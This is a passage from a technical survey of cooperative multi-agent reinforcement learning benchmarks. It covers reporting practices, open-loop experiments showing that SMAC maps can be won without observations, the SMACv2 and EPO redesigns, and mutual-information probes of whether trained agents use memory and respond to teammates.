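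The speed helps some algorithms more than others. QMIX and other off-policy methods learn from stored past episodes, which fill the graphics card's memory. Rutherford and colleagues left Hanabi and the largest SMAX maps out of one comparison for this reason. An average training run on SMAX took 10 minutes with PPO and 60 with Q-learning. Researchers who choose tests for speed may therefore favour PPO methods for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

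JaxMARL recommends testing cooperative CTDE methods on at least all the SMAX scenarios, Hanabi with two to five players, and Overcooked. Rutherford and colleagues average within each environment first so that SMAX doesn't dominate the result because it has the most maps.

The Python package *MARL-eval* implements the protocol's calculations. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) is a training library for PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, with nine algorithms and environments that include SMACv2 and MPE. It keeps all settings in separate files and can save results in the format that MARL-eval reads.

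Software can't make up for too few runs, however. BenchMARL's own first benchmark trained each algorithm three times on each of three robot-control tasks and reported bootstrap intervals. Three scores allow only ten different resamples per task, compared with 92,378 for ten scores, so the intervals are very rough. *Mava*, a JAX library from InstaDeep, where several of the protocol's designers worked, comes closer to the recommendations. InstaDeep tested its algorithms on 45 scenarios from six groups of environments, with 40 tuning trials per algorithm and 10 runs per scenario.

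### Reporting since 2022

Nobody seems to have repeated the 75-paper count for later years, so the evidence on whether reporting has improved comes from a smaller review and from individual papers. The review, *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), covers agents that learn from recorded episodes without playing new ones. It found that no SMAC map appeared in all the papers it examined, that five was the most common number of runs, and that papers typically did not report hardware or training time. Papadopoulos and colleagues made the same complaint about training times in the wider field in 2025.

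Measures of spread seem to be more common now. *MAGIC* (2026) gives standard deviations and describes its statistical tests, and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives 95 per cent confidence intervals. Both include a checklist on which authors state whether they report error bars, which has probably encouraged the practice. However, both rely on five runs, half the number in the protocol. In a neighbouring field, *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their environment, notes that many papers still give averages without confidence intervals.

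Researchers also still choose their own maps and measures. *QSIM* (2026) tests a change to QMIX on eight SMAC maps chosen to cover a range of difficulty. The list leaves out corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 27m_vs_30m, three of the maps where scores have varied most between algorithms. The omission may be innocent, and the paper adds results on SMACv2, but readers cannot check how the new method performs on the missing maps.

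*MARPO* (2025) uses some scenarios from SMAC-Hard, a version of SMAC with more varied opponents, and reports the average win rate over the final 2 million training steps. If a team's win rate rose steadily from 60 to 100 per cent over those steps, the average would be about 80 per cent, but testing its best policy, as the protocol specifies, would give close to 100 per cent.

The same map name can refer to different tests. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) uses SMACv2 settings, with random starting positions, but labels them with SMAC names such as 8m and MMM2. The paper explains this, but copying its MMM2 score into a table of SMAC results would mix two different tests.

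*GARDEN* (2026), which automates reward design, is an example of stricter practice. It reports 10 training runs for every held-out condition on SMAX and Overcooked, with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a run) used for each reward compared. The researchers chose the held-out scenarios before the main experiments, and they disclose that they had already looked at one of the SMAX scenarios in pilot runs.

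## Tests that hide what agents see, and the SMACv2 redesign

Researchers can test whether a winning SMAC team responds to what it observes or repeats memorised moves by hiding the agents' observations, retraining the agents and measuring how much the win rate drops. Ellis and colleagues did this and found that teams could win on many SMAC maps without observing any units. They then built SMACv2, which changes the armies and starting positions in every battle so that a memorised plan no longer works.

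### When a memorised plan is enough

An open-loop policy chooses actions from the time step and the agent's identity alone, while a closed-loop policy also responds to observations. If a task always starts in the same state, and a given joint action in a given state always has the same result, then some open-loop policy does as well as any closed-loop one.

To see why, let $u$ stand for the whole sequence of joint actions in an episode. With a fixed start and deterministic dynamics, each sequence leads to exactly one return, $G(u)$. A joint policy $\pi$ may still produce different sequences in different episodes, because its agents act partly at random or receive noisy observations. Its expected return is therefore an average over sequences:

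$$J(\pi) = \sum_u P_\pi(u)\,G(u) \;\le\; \max_u G(u)$$

A team's average return can't be higher than the return from the best sequence of actions. If each agent memorises its part of that sequence, the team does at least as well as any team whose agents respond to what they see.

For example, suppose two soldiers, A and B, face two enemies. An enemy dies if both soldiers shoot it in the same step. One enemy comes into range at step 1 and the other at step 2, and any enemy that survives a step in range kills both soldiers. If enemy 1 always arrives first, the plan "both shoot 1, then both shoot 2" wins every battle.

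If a coin toss decides which enemy arrives first, the memorised plan wins half the battles. No other fixed plan does better, because the first shots have to go to one enemy or the other. The closed-loop rule "shoot whichever enemy is in range" still wins every battle. With five enemies arriving in random order, the best fixed plan wins one battle in 120.

The coin toss forces the soldiers to look, but they don't depend on each other because both see the same thing. If only A can see the enemies, B has to shoot A's target without knowing which it is, unless A can pass the information on, perhaps by stepping left or right where B can see it. Ellis and colleagues call this meaningful partial observability: one agent observes something that matters to another agent's present or future choice, and the other can't see or infer it. They argue that a task without it is not truly decentralised, and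 that the worst-case hardness of Dec-POMDPs depends on it.

Even meaningful partial observability doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to signal. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two agents that must cross a barrier through either of two passages, each of which has room for two small agents or one large one. Their sizes change between episodes, and neither can see the other's. If they knew each other's sizes, two small agents would both take the shorter passage. Since they don't, the best solution is for each agent always to use its own passage. The agents can settle on this convention in training and then ignore size.

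### Winning on SMAC without looking

In their first experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained closed-loop and open-loop versions of MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop agents received SMAC's usual observations plus the time step, and the open-loop agents received only the time step and an agent number. Both versions could use the true state during training, in MAPPO's critic and QMIX's mixing network. The researchers trained open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

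| Result without observations | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO did as well as with observations | bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z |
| MAPPO did much worse than with observations, but still learned | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither learned a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

QMIX also did well on MMM2. The open-loop policies were clearly worse than the closed-loop ones on average, but there was no difference on easy maps.

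If a team wins without observations, the map doesn't require them, but a loss is weaker evidence because training may have missed a winning sequence of actions. This must have happened to MAPPO on 2c_vs_64zg, because QMIX found a good open-loop policy there. On corridor, the winning plan is hard to discover even with full observations. A memorised plan may therefore be able to win some of the four maps in the last row.

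The open-loop agents still got some information about the battle from SMAC's action mask, which rules out attacks on enemies that are dead or out of range. In the coin-toss battle, an agent with this mask could win every time by ranking "shoot 1" above "shoot 2" at each step. When enemy 2 arrives first, the mask removes "shoot 1", so the agent shoots the right target without using any observations. Some of the open-loop agents' success on SMAC may come from the mask rather than from memorised action sequences.

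Some of the closed-loop teams were also weak. On 5m_vs_6m, MAPPO's win rate during training stayed below 50 per cent even with observations, whereas Yu and colleagues reached a test win rate of 89 per cent. Ellis and colleagues left out Yu and colleagues' changes to observations and state because these would have complicated the code. Stronger closed-loop teams might have widened the gap over open-loop teams on harder maps. Their weakness matters less on the easy maps, where open-loop MAPPO already did well.

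MABrax, where several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body, shares this weakness with SMAC. In 2025, Tessera and colleagues trained agents in MABrax without any observations, not even the time step, and the agents still earned non-trivial returns on a range of robots.

### Predicting the value of a battle from the clock

The second experiment tested how much QMIX's estimates of team value depend on what is happening in the battle. On each map, Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX three times and recorded battles by the trained teams. They replaced chosen features of the recorded observations and states with zeros, then trained a second network to predict the team values QMIX had computed from the full data. They used 8,192 battles to train this network and 4,096 to test it. With every feature hidden, the network had little information except how long the battle had lasted.

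The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of the average team value. The last three rows are from SMACv2 scenarios with five units on each side.

| Map | Error with everything hidden | Error with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| corridor | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7% | 4.1% |
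| 6h_vs_8z | 12% | 5.2% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 21% | 14% |
| SMACv2, Protoss | 18% | 6.0% |
| SMACv2, Terran | 24% | 9.5% |
| SMACv2, Zerg | 33% | 16% |

Hiding everything raised the error by 1 to 7 percentage points on the SMAC maps and by 12 to 18 on SMACv2. The error on 5m_vs_6m was high, at 21 per cent, but it was already 14 per cent with nothing hidden.

Ellis and colleagues conclude that SMAC's observations add little to predictions of the team value. This finding is weaker evidence than the open-loop experiment. The predictions could be accurate because a trained team's battles all unfold in much the same way, and the team might need its observations to keep the battles similar. On corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, predictions from the clock are within 9 per cent of the value, yet open-loop agents failed on both maps. The values of a good and a bad action may also differ by less than the prediction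 error.

They also hid only some of the features, which gives an idea of how much teammates matter. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding the enemies' health and shields raised the error from 1.8 to 5.6 per cent, while hiding everything about the other Colossus raised it only to 1.9 per cent. On the Protoss scenario in SMACv2, hiding all information about teammates raised the error from 6.0 to 10.2 per cent, and hiding the enemies raised it to 11.6 per cent.

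### What SMACv2 randomises

SMACv2 keeps SMAC's interface, so code written for one needs few changes to run on the other. It makes three main changes to the battles.

**Unit types.** Before each battle, SMACv2 draws every unit at random from three types. StarCraft II doesn't allow units from different races on one team, so each scenario uses a single race:

| Race | 45% chance each | 10% chance |
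|---|---|---|
| Terran (human) | Marine, Marauder | Medivac |
| Zerg | Zergling, Hydralisk | Baneling |
| Protoss | Stalker, Zealot | Colossus |

The third type is rare because too many of these units would distort the battles. With many Banelings, for example, the agents learn to spread out and hide in corners so that they may win by default if the enemy Banelings explode. With the chosen probabilities, about 59 per cent of five-unit teams have no rare unit and about 8 per cent have two or more.

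**Starting positions.** In a "reflect" start, the team's units appear at random places on one side of the map, and the enemies appear at the mirror-image positions on the other. In a "surround" start, the team begins in the centre, with enemies along the four diagonals.

SMAC gave every unit the same sight and shooting ranges. SMACv2 uses each unit type's true ranges from StarCraft II, but sets a minimum attack range of 2 because attacking at their true range was too hard for close-combat units.

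Each agent also observes its own position on the map and the direction it is facing.

SMACv2 has 15 scenarios, five for each race. Three of each five are symmetric, with 5, 10 or 20 units on each side and the same mix of unit types in both armies. In the other two, 10 units face 11 and 20 face 23, and the types of the extra enemies are drawn with the same probabilities.

SMACv2 tests whether agents can handle battles they have not seen before, but Ellis and colleagues use the same probabilities in training and testing, so the test battles are new draws from a familiar distribution. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SMACv2 as creating a shift between training and test conditions, but the original design includes no such shift. Researchers could add one by training on one set of probabilities and testing on another, which SMACv2's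 code makes easy.

### The first results

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO, QPLEX and an open-loop version of MAPPO on SMACv2 for 10 million steps, with three random seeds per scenario. The open-loop policy failed on all 15 scenarios, including those where QMIX and MAPPO often won. This is the most important result, and three seeds are enough to support it because the failure was so consistent. Ellis and colleagues did not try an open-loop QMIX on SMACv2, although QMIX had learned an open-loop policy on SMAC's 2c_vs_64zg where MAPPO could not. Still, any fixed plan seems unlikely to do well when armies and positions are random.

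Their comparison of the other algorithms had these results:

- QMIX was generally ahead of MAPPO. It won by a wide margin with 20 Protoss units on each side and with 10 against 11. Elsewhere the final win rates were similar, but QMIX needed fewer battles to reach them.
- MAPPO was still improving at the end of training on several of the larger scenarios, so a longer run might have changed the order.
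- IPPO and MAPPO scored almost the same.
- QPLEX was worse than QMIX on several scenarios, especially with 20 units on each side.
- Win rates were very low when the enemy had extra units, above all with 20 against 23. On the symmetric scenarios, larger teams did about as well as smaller ones, and the Zerg scenarios were the hardest for every algorithm.

Small differences in this comparison mean little because each test had only 20 battles. If a team's true win rate is 50%, its measured win rate has a standard deviation of about 11 points, before counting the differences between training runs. Ellis and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for QMIX and nine for MAPPO, but gave IPPO mostly MAPPO's settings and QPLEX the ones from its original paper. Since Hu and colleagues had raised QMIX's scores a lot by changing only its settings, QPLEX's lower scores may be due to tuning. IPPO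 and MAPPO tied, as Yu and colleagues had found on most SMAC maps, and Ellis and colleagues take this as a sign that MAPPO gains little from the central state.

The SMACv2 paper then undid the changes one at a time on the five-unit scenarios, using only MAPPO because it trains faster. Without random starting positions, MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. Reflect and surround starts were about equally hard, and mixing them added no difficulty. Teams of a single unit type were also easier, particularly teams of close-combat units, because the scripted opponent chases aggressively and could be lured out of position. The change of ranges had only a small effect.

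A feed-forward network did significantly worse than a recurrent one but still learned reasonable policies. Tessera and colleagues also found a large advantage for recurrent agents on a SMACv2-style map in SMAX, and their 2026 audit examined such maps more closely with statistical tests. Ellis and colleagues see fighting well in many different situations as the main difficulty of SMACv2, and coping with hidden information as the second.

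### The Extended Partial Observability challenge

Random battles force agents to use their observations, but the agents may still all see the same things. On SMAC, units start close together and can see farther than they can shoot, so an agent can usually attack whatever it sees without information from its teammates. The Extended Partial Observability (EPO) challenge adds information that only some agents have.

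It works as follows:

1. The first agent to see an enemy always sees it normally from then on. If several agents see it at the same step, a random draw picks one of them.
2. For every other agent, the environment makes one random draw for that enemy, which succeeds with probability $p$.
3. If the draw succeeds, the agent sees the enemy whenever it is within sight range. If it fails, the enemy stays invisible to that agent for the rest of the battle, even at close range.
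4. If the first agent dies, the next teammate to come within sight of the enemy takes over its role, and the environment draws again for the others.

Six agents fight five enemies in each of three scenarios, one per race. At $p = 1$ nothing is hidden. At $p = 0$, the recommended setting, only one agent at a time can see any given enemy. The agents still need to concentrate their fire, so they have to infer the target from their teammates' behaviour. At $p = 0.5$, an enemy within everyone's range is visible to 3.5 of the six agents on average, and to all six only one time in 32.

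EPO also removes the action mask. With the mask, an agent could strongly favor attacking and rely on the mask to cancel impossible attacks, and results at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ then hardly differed. Without it, an agent that picks an impossible attack wastes its turn.

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO on EPO with three seeds. At $p = 1$ the teams came close to solving some scenarios, while at $p = 0$ they struggled to reach even modest win rates. Results at $p = 0.5$ were about as poor as at $p = 0$. The gap between $p = 1$ and $p = 0$ was smaller for QMIX, which may mean it makes better use of the true state in training.

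The large gap between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ is good evidence that the hidden information matters, since the two settings differ in nothing else. Its size is harder to interpret because it depends on the set-up. Ellis and colleagues reached their set-up after finding smaller gaps with the mask in place and with five agents against five. Nobody knows how often an ideal team would win at $p = 0$. Some of the gap may be due to the algorithms, and some may be unavoidable when agents can't send messages. A hand-written signalling strategy, or a team allowed to send messages, would give a useful reference point.

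### Results in 2025 and 2026

Algorithms still win far less often on SMACv2 than on SMAC. *MAGIC* reports final win rates over five seeds for a new algorithm and five competitors. On SMACv2 with five Protoss units on each side, the new algorithm won 66.5 per cent of battles, and the best competitor, SCIC, won 52.4. MAPPO won 47.5 and QMIX 36.8, whereas Ellis and colleagues had generally found QMIX ahead of MAPPO. On five original SMAC maps, the new algorithm's win rates ranged from 83 to 98 per cent.

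The baselines in *MAGIC* look weak, however. On corridor, it reports 48 per cent for QMIX and 55 for MAPPO, although Hu and colleagues had reached 100 per cent with QMIX and Yu and colleagues 100 with MAPPO. If the baselines were also weak on SMACv2, the true lead over MAPPO there could be smaller than 19 points.

A gain on SMAC may also fail to carry over to SMACv2. The method in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) did not repeat its SMAC result there. The paper suggests that on SMAC the method can learn from the same armies over and over, whereas SMACv2 keeps changing them. But its SMACv2 runs were also much shorter than the QMIX and MAPPO runs they were compared with, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing armies from that of shorter training. The paper treats these scores as provisional.

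Randomisation does not always make learning harder. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) tested algorithms with sparse rewards. IPPO never won a battle on 3m, 2s3z or 6h_vs_8z, but according to the main text it won a non-trivial share on SMACv2. This result is uncertain because one caption gives the share as effectively zero. A plausible explanation is that random battles are sometimes easy, so a team can win one by luck and learn from it, while a team that always faces the same hard battle may never win. On the scenario with ten agents, the paper's own method had a higher win rate than IPPO and MAPPO, but MAPPO did better with five.

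Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers choose different scenarios. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use only the three scenarios with five units on each side. *MUTE* (2026) uses the three with ten. This leaves out the scenarios with extra enemies, where Ellis and colleagues found the lowest win rates and a better algorithm would have the most room to improve on them. New scores on EPO are even scarcer, so the original baselines remain the main reference.

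Nobody seems to have counted how many papers still report only the original SMAC, but it is still in use. *Shapley Machine* (2025) takes its StarCraft tests from four original maps, 5m_vs_6m, 8m_vs_9m, 10m_vs_11m and 3s5z. On 3s5z, MAPPO did as well without observations as with them. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses SMAC and justifies its recurrent network by the environment's "severe partial observability", which is hard to reconcile with the open-loop results.

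One reason to keep the old maps is to compare results with earlier work. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026), which trains agents from recorded battles, uses five SMAC maps and three SMACv2 scenarios, following earlier papers' choices so that it can compare scores directly. Running both is a sensible compromise, but the SMAC maps may add little when scores are close to 100 per cent. On 25m, for example, *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports win rates above 99 per cent for its new method, MAPPO and IPPO.

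### How much SMACv2 really hides

The main criticism of SMACv2 is that agents still see nearly everything they need. In *GlobeDiff*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the agents' sight range from 9 to 3 and retrained MAPPO. Its win rate fell by only 0.03, which they attributed to how much useful information the observations still contained.

The sight-range result may exaggerate how little the agents need to see, because the action mask can reveal what a shorter range hides. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) reports this problem in its own SMAC tests, where the mask could still show agents that they were able to attack an enemy outside their reduced sight range of 5. The effect should be stronger at a range of 3, and Yang and colleagues do not mention removing the mask. A better test would both hide enemies and remove the mask, as EPO does.

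Yang and colleagues responded by making their own harder versions of SMAC and SMACv2, in which agents can't observe an enemy's type or health. Much of this is not meaningful partial observability by Ellis and colleagues' definition. If no agent can see an enemy's health, no teammate can supply it, and an agent has to estimate it from what it remembers of the battle. Information from teammates also didn't always help in their SMACv2 experiments. MAPPO's agents did worse on some maps when they were given each other's observations as well as their own, perhaps simply because the longer input was harder to learn from.

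*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) introduced an earlier alternative, MessySMAC, because SMAC's observations are exact and its starting states barely vary. MessySMAC adds noise by flipping the sign of observed values with a set probability, so an enemy to the east can appear to be in the west. It also begins each battle with a number of random steps. An agent can correct many of the observation errors without help from its teammates by comparing observations over time, so MessySMAC, like the versions by Yang and colleagues, is a better test of memory than of cooperation.

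Ellis and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. SMACv2 covers only StarCraft battles, so they recommend testing on several benchmarks. Learning agents can also control only one side, so every team fights the same scripted opponent.

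## Measuring whether trained agents use memory and respond to each other

Retraining agents without observations shows whether a team could win that way, but not how an ordinary team wins, since agents may ignore the observations they receive. Researchers can study how an ordinary team wins by recording trained agents and measuring how strongly each agent's actions depend on its observations, its memory and its teammates. Tessera and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper, using a small game of their own and a few standard testbeds, and in a 2026 paper that audited 37 scenarios.

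### The Prediction Game

In the Prediction Game, which Tessera and colleagues designed in 2025, each of four agents picks one of four actions at every step and guesses which action each of the other three will pick. All four agents receive the same reward, which depends only on how accurate the guesses are. An agent observes only what its two neighbours did on the previous step.

Teams were trained with IPPO, with a separate network for each agent, and each experiment was repeated 10 times. In some teams, the agents were blind. They received no observations, no time step and no record of their own past actions, so they could learn only from the reward.

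| Type of agent | Score after training together | Score with two teammates replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind teams came within about 10 per cent of the best score. A blind feed-forward network receives the same input at every step, so it chooses actions with the same probabilities each time. To reach 9.23, each agent must almost always play one particular action, and its teammates must have learned during training which one it is. Such an arbitrary agreement is called a convention.

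The agents that could see probably relied on conventions too. Tessera and colleagues checked this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{H}(Y) - \mathbb{H}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, the average uncertainty, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. The mutual information between an agent's observation and its action equals the entropy of the action if the observation always determines the action, and zero if the two are unrelated. In the Prediction Game the maximum is 8 bits, two for the agent's own action and two for each of its three guesses. The estimates were low for both observations and the recurrent network's memory, as one would expect from agents that do the same thing in every episode.

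In the next test, two of the four trained agents were replaced with partners that repeat an action for a set number of steps before moving on to the next, in a fixed cycle such as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3. Scores roughly halved for every type of agent. Learners that knew nothing about the newcomers would show the same drop, if only the learners' guesses count and all guesses count equally. Each learner would still predict its fellow learner correctly and would be right about each newcomer a quarter of the time, giving an accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

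Agents that could see the newcomers did no better, within the margin of error, than agents that could not. Yet they would have done better by guessing that a partner will repeat its last action, which is right two times out of three when the partner holds each action for three steps.

Finally, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two cycling partners. The partners began each episode at a random point in their cycles, so the agents couldn't succeed by agreeing on actions in advance. Recurrent agents learned to predict the partners well, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. A feed-forward agent can see a neighbour's last action but can't count how often the neighbour has repeated it, so it can't tell when a change is due. Mutual information between observations and actions, and between memory and actions, was now much higher. The networks could use what they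 saw and remembered, but they learned to do so only when the task required it.

### Conventions as a sign of a weak testbed

Other researchers had already noticed that teams form brittle conventions, and had changed the training algorithms in response. Tessera and colleagues argue that a convention that ignores observations is evidence against the benchmark. If agents can succeed without observing or remembering anything, a high score shows little about how they handle partial observability. Tessera and colleagues want tasks that agents can solve only by using their observations and by reasoning from memory about their teammates.

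Other experiments suggest that agents keep track of their partners when doing so helps. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a single recurrent agent in Overcooked with partners that did not learn. The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent had an extra action that told its partner which of the two jobs to do. The training did not reward the agent for modelling its partner, and the agent had to find out how fast each partner was by watching.

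After training, Mon-Williams and colleagues fitted linear models to predict a partner's speed from the agent's memory. The models did no better than chance at the start of an episode and improved as the agent saw more of its partner. They worked best on agents trained with many partners, and much less well on agents that had met the same variety of partners but couldn't assign the jobs. Agents trained with many partners also produced more soup with unfamiliar partners than feed-forward agents did, or recurrent agents trained with only one partner.

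These experiments support the view that the task determines whether agents use memory to model others, but they do not show that conventions are bad in themselves. Keeping to one side of the road is a convention, and so is the code that two agents develop in *Simple Speaker Listener*, although the listener has to observe the message to use it. A team that will always work together may lose little by relying on a convention that does not depend on observations, and it will be less affected by faulty sensors.

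The Prediction Game is also an extreme case. It rewards agents only for being predictable, so doing the same thing every time is a perfect solution, whereas a StarCraft team has to defeat an enemy as well. The Prediction Game shows that high scores can hide a shortcut, but not how often this happens in standard testbeds.

### The probes in the 2026 audit

To answer that question, Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO agents, each with and without memory, on 37 scenarios from MPE, SMAX, MABrax, Hanabi and two versions of Overcooked. They tuned the settings for each scenario, used 10 random seeds and gave every agent its own network. They then recorded the trained teams and computed several statistics, which they call diagnostics or probes.

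The simplest is the memory gap. It is the difference in average return between a recurrent team and a feed-forward team trained with the same algorithm and seed:

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{recurrent}}) - J(\pi_{\text{feed-forward}})$$

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. If memory made no difference, the probability that agents with memory do better in all of ten pairs would be 1 in 1,024.

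The other probes use conditional mutual information. $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ when $Z$ is already known. Let $O^i_t$ be agent $i$'s observation at step $t$, $A^i_t$ its action, $M^i_t$ its memory, and $\tau^i_{t-1}$ its history of observations and actions through step $t-1$.

History–action relevance (HAR) measures how much an agent's memory reveals about its action beyond what its current observation reveals:

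$$\text{HAR} = I(M^i_t;\, A^i_t \mid O^i_t)$$

A companion measure, observation–action relevance (OAR), is the plain mutual information between the current observation and the action.

Private information flow (PIF) is meant to detect whether one agent's knowledge matters for another's choices. It measures how much agent $i$'s history and observation reveal about agent $j$'s action, beyond what $j$'s own history and observation reveal:

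$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = I(\tau^i_{t-1}, O^i_t;\, A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1}, O^j_t)$$

Action–action coupling (AA) measures how closely two agents' simultaneous actions are linked, beyond what their current observations explain:

$$\text{AA} = I(A^i_t;\, A^j_t \mid O^i_t, O^j_t)$$

Directed action information (DAI) measures how much agent $i$'s past reveals about $j$'s next action, beyond what $j$'s own past reveals, averaged over the $T$ steps of an episode:

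$$\text{DAI}_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau^i_{t-1};\, A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1})$$

Tessera and colleagues divide each of these by the uncertainty that remains about the action, which gives a score from 0 to 1.

### Coordinated in step, or responding

A small example shows how coupling and directed information differ. Suppose agents A and B see a blank screen at every step, and both have learned to go left on odd steps and right on even ones. Half the time both go left, and half the time both go right. Each agent goes left half the time overall, so the action coupling is

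$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Seeing A's move removes all uncertainty about B's move at that moment. But the directed information from A to B is zero, because B's next move follows from its own last one and A's past doesn't help predict it.

This pair also has a history–action relevance of one bit, because each agent's memory has to record whether the step is odd or even. An agent that only tracks time therefore passes a test of memory use.

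Now suppose A tosses a coin at each step to choose its move, and B responds by copying A's previous move. Their simultaneous moves are unrelated, so the coupling is zero. From the second step on, B's next move can be predicted exactly from A's past moves but not at all from B's own, so the directed information is one bit per step.

Estimates of mutual information from finite recordings tend to come out above zero even for unrelated quantities. If two people each toss a coin ten times, their results will usually match slightly more or less often than expected, which makes the estimate positive. Tessera and colleagues correct for this with a permutation baseline. They shuffle the order of each agent's actions separately within every episode, recompute the probe, and count a result as positive only if the value from the real recording exceeds the average from the shuffled ones. In the left-right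 example, the shuffled moves would match only by chance, and the coupling would fall to about zero.

The value kept for each run was the highest among its agents. A scenario passed a test if at least one of the four combinations of algorithm and network passed. For the memory test, the gap also had to be statistically significant.

### Results in 37 scenarios

The table shows how many scenarios passed each test. "SMAX, old maps" are copies of SMAC maps with fixed armies and starting positions, and "SMAX, random maps" imitate SMACv2.

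| Testbed | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, old maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, random maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

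Memory significantly raised the return in 16 scenarios, or 43 per cent. MPE was the only testbed where every scenario passed all four tests. Going by the counts, at most five scenarios elsewhere could have passed all four, four in SMAX and one in MABrax. Surprisingly, the smallest and oldest tasks did best. In *Simple Speaker Listener*, where the speaker can send only one of three messages, the median gain from memory was 14.8. In *Simple Spread*, where each agent sees every position but not its teammates' velocities, the median gain was only 2.5. Agents with memory can work out the velocities by comparing two observations, which may explain the small gain.

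Memory can fail to help either because the task does not need it or because the algorithm does not learn to use it. Hanabi is probably an example of the second case, since a player's hints stay useful for several turns. Tessera and colleagues attribute the result there to IPPO and MAPPO failing to exploit memory. Their 2025 paper gives a different reason, that agents have less to remember because their observations in this version include the entire discard pile.

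Recurrent networks can also be harder to train. Agents in Overcooked V1 can see everything, yet the recurrent teams scored a median of 220 points less than the feed-forward teams on one of its kitchens. A gap near zero could therefore mean that memory helps but the harder training cancels out the benefit.

A positive gap can also be misleading, because a recurrent network can count time steps, while a feed-forward network has to be given them. Ellis and colleagues found that some SMAC teams could win with only the time step and an agent number. In SMAX, the largest gains from memory came on 2s3z (1.24), 3s5z (1.17) and 8m (1.13). On the first two of these maps in the original SMAC, open-loop MAPPO did as well as MAPPO with observations. The recurrent agents may have used memory partly to count steps. Giving the feed-forward agents the time step would test this.

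### Errors in the estimates

History–action relevance was above the baseline in all 37 scenarios, which Tessera and colleagues take as a sign that trained policies always depend on their history to some degree. The scores for feed-forward agents cast doubt on how well the estimator measures this dependence. A feed-forward network chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its true relevance is zero. Yet feed-forward IPPO scored 0.46 on the MABrax robot ant_4x2, while the recurrent version, which has memory, scored 0.02. In Overcooked V1's *Coordination Ring*, the scores were 0.17 without memory and 0.09 with it.

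The likely cause is that observations are long lists of numbers, and the estimator, which compares each recorded moment with similar ones, misses some of what they reveal about the action. Past observations resemble the current one, so they supply some of the missing information. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are biased, especially with long histories, and use the baseline to correct for this. But shuffling an agent's actions also breaks their link with its own observations, so the bias may differ between the shuffled and real data.

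The same problem is more serious for private information flow. When the agents act, B's network receives only B's observations and memory, so what A knows can affect B's action only through these. A probe that fully accounted for B's history would therefore return exactly zero for every team whose members act separately, however much they depended on each other. Any positive score must come from information in B's history that the estimator failed to extract. For example, if both agents are standing near the same enemy, A's records give the estimator a second source of the facts B is acting on.

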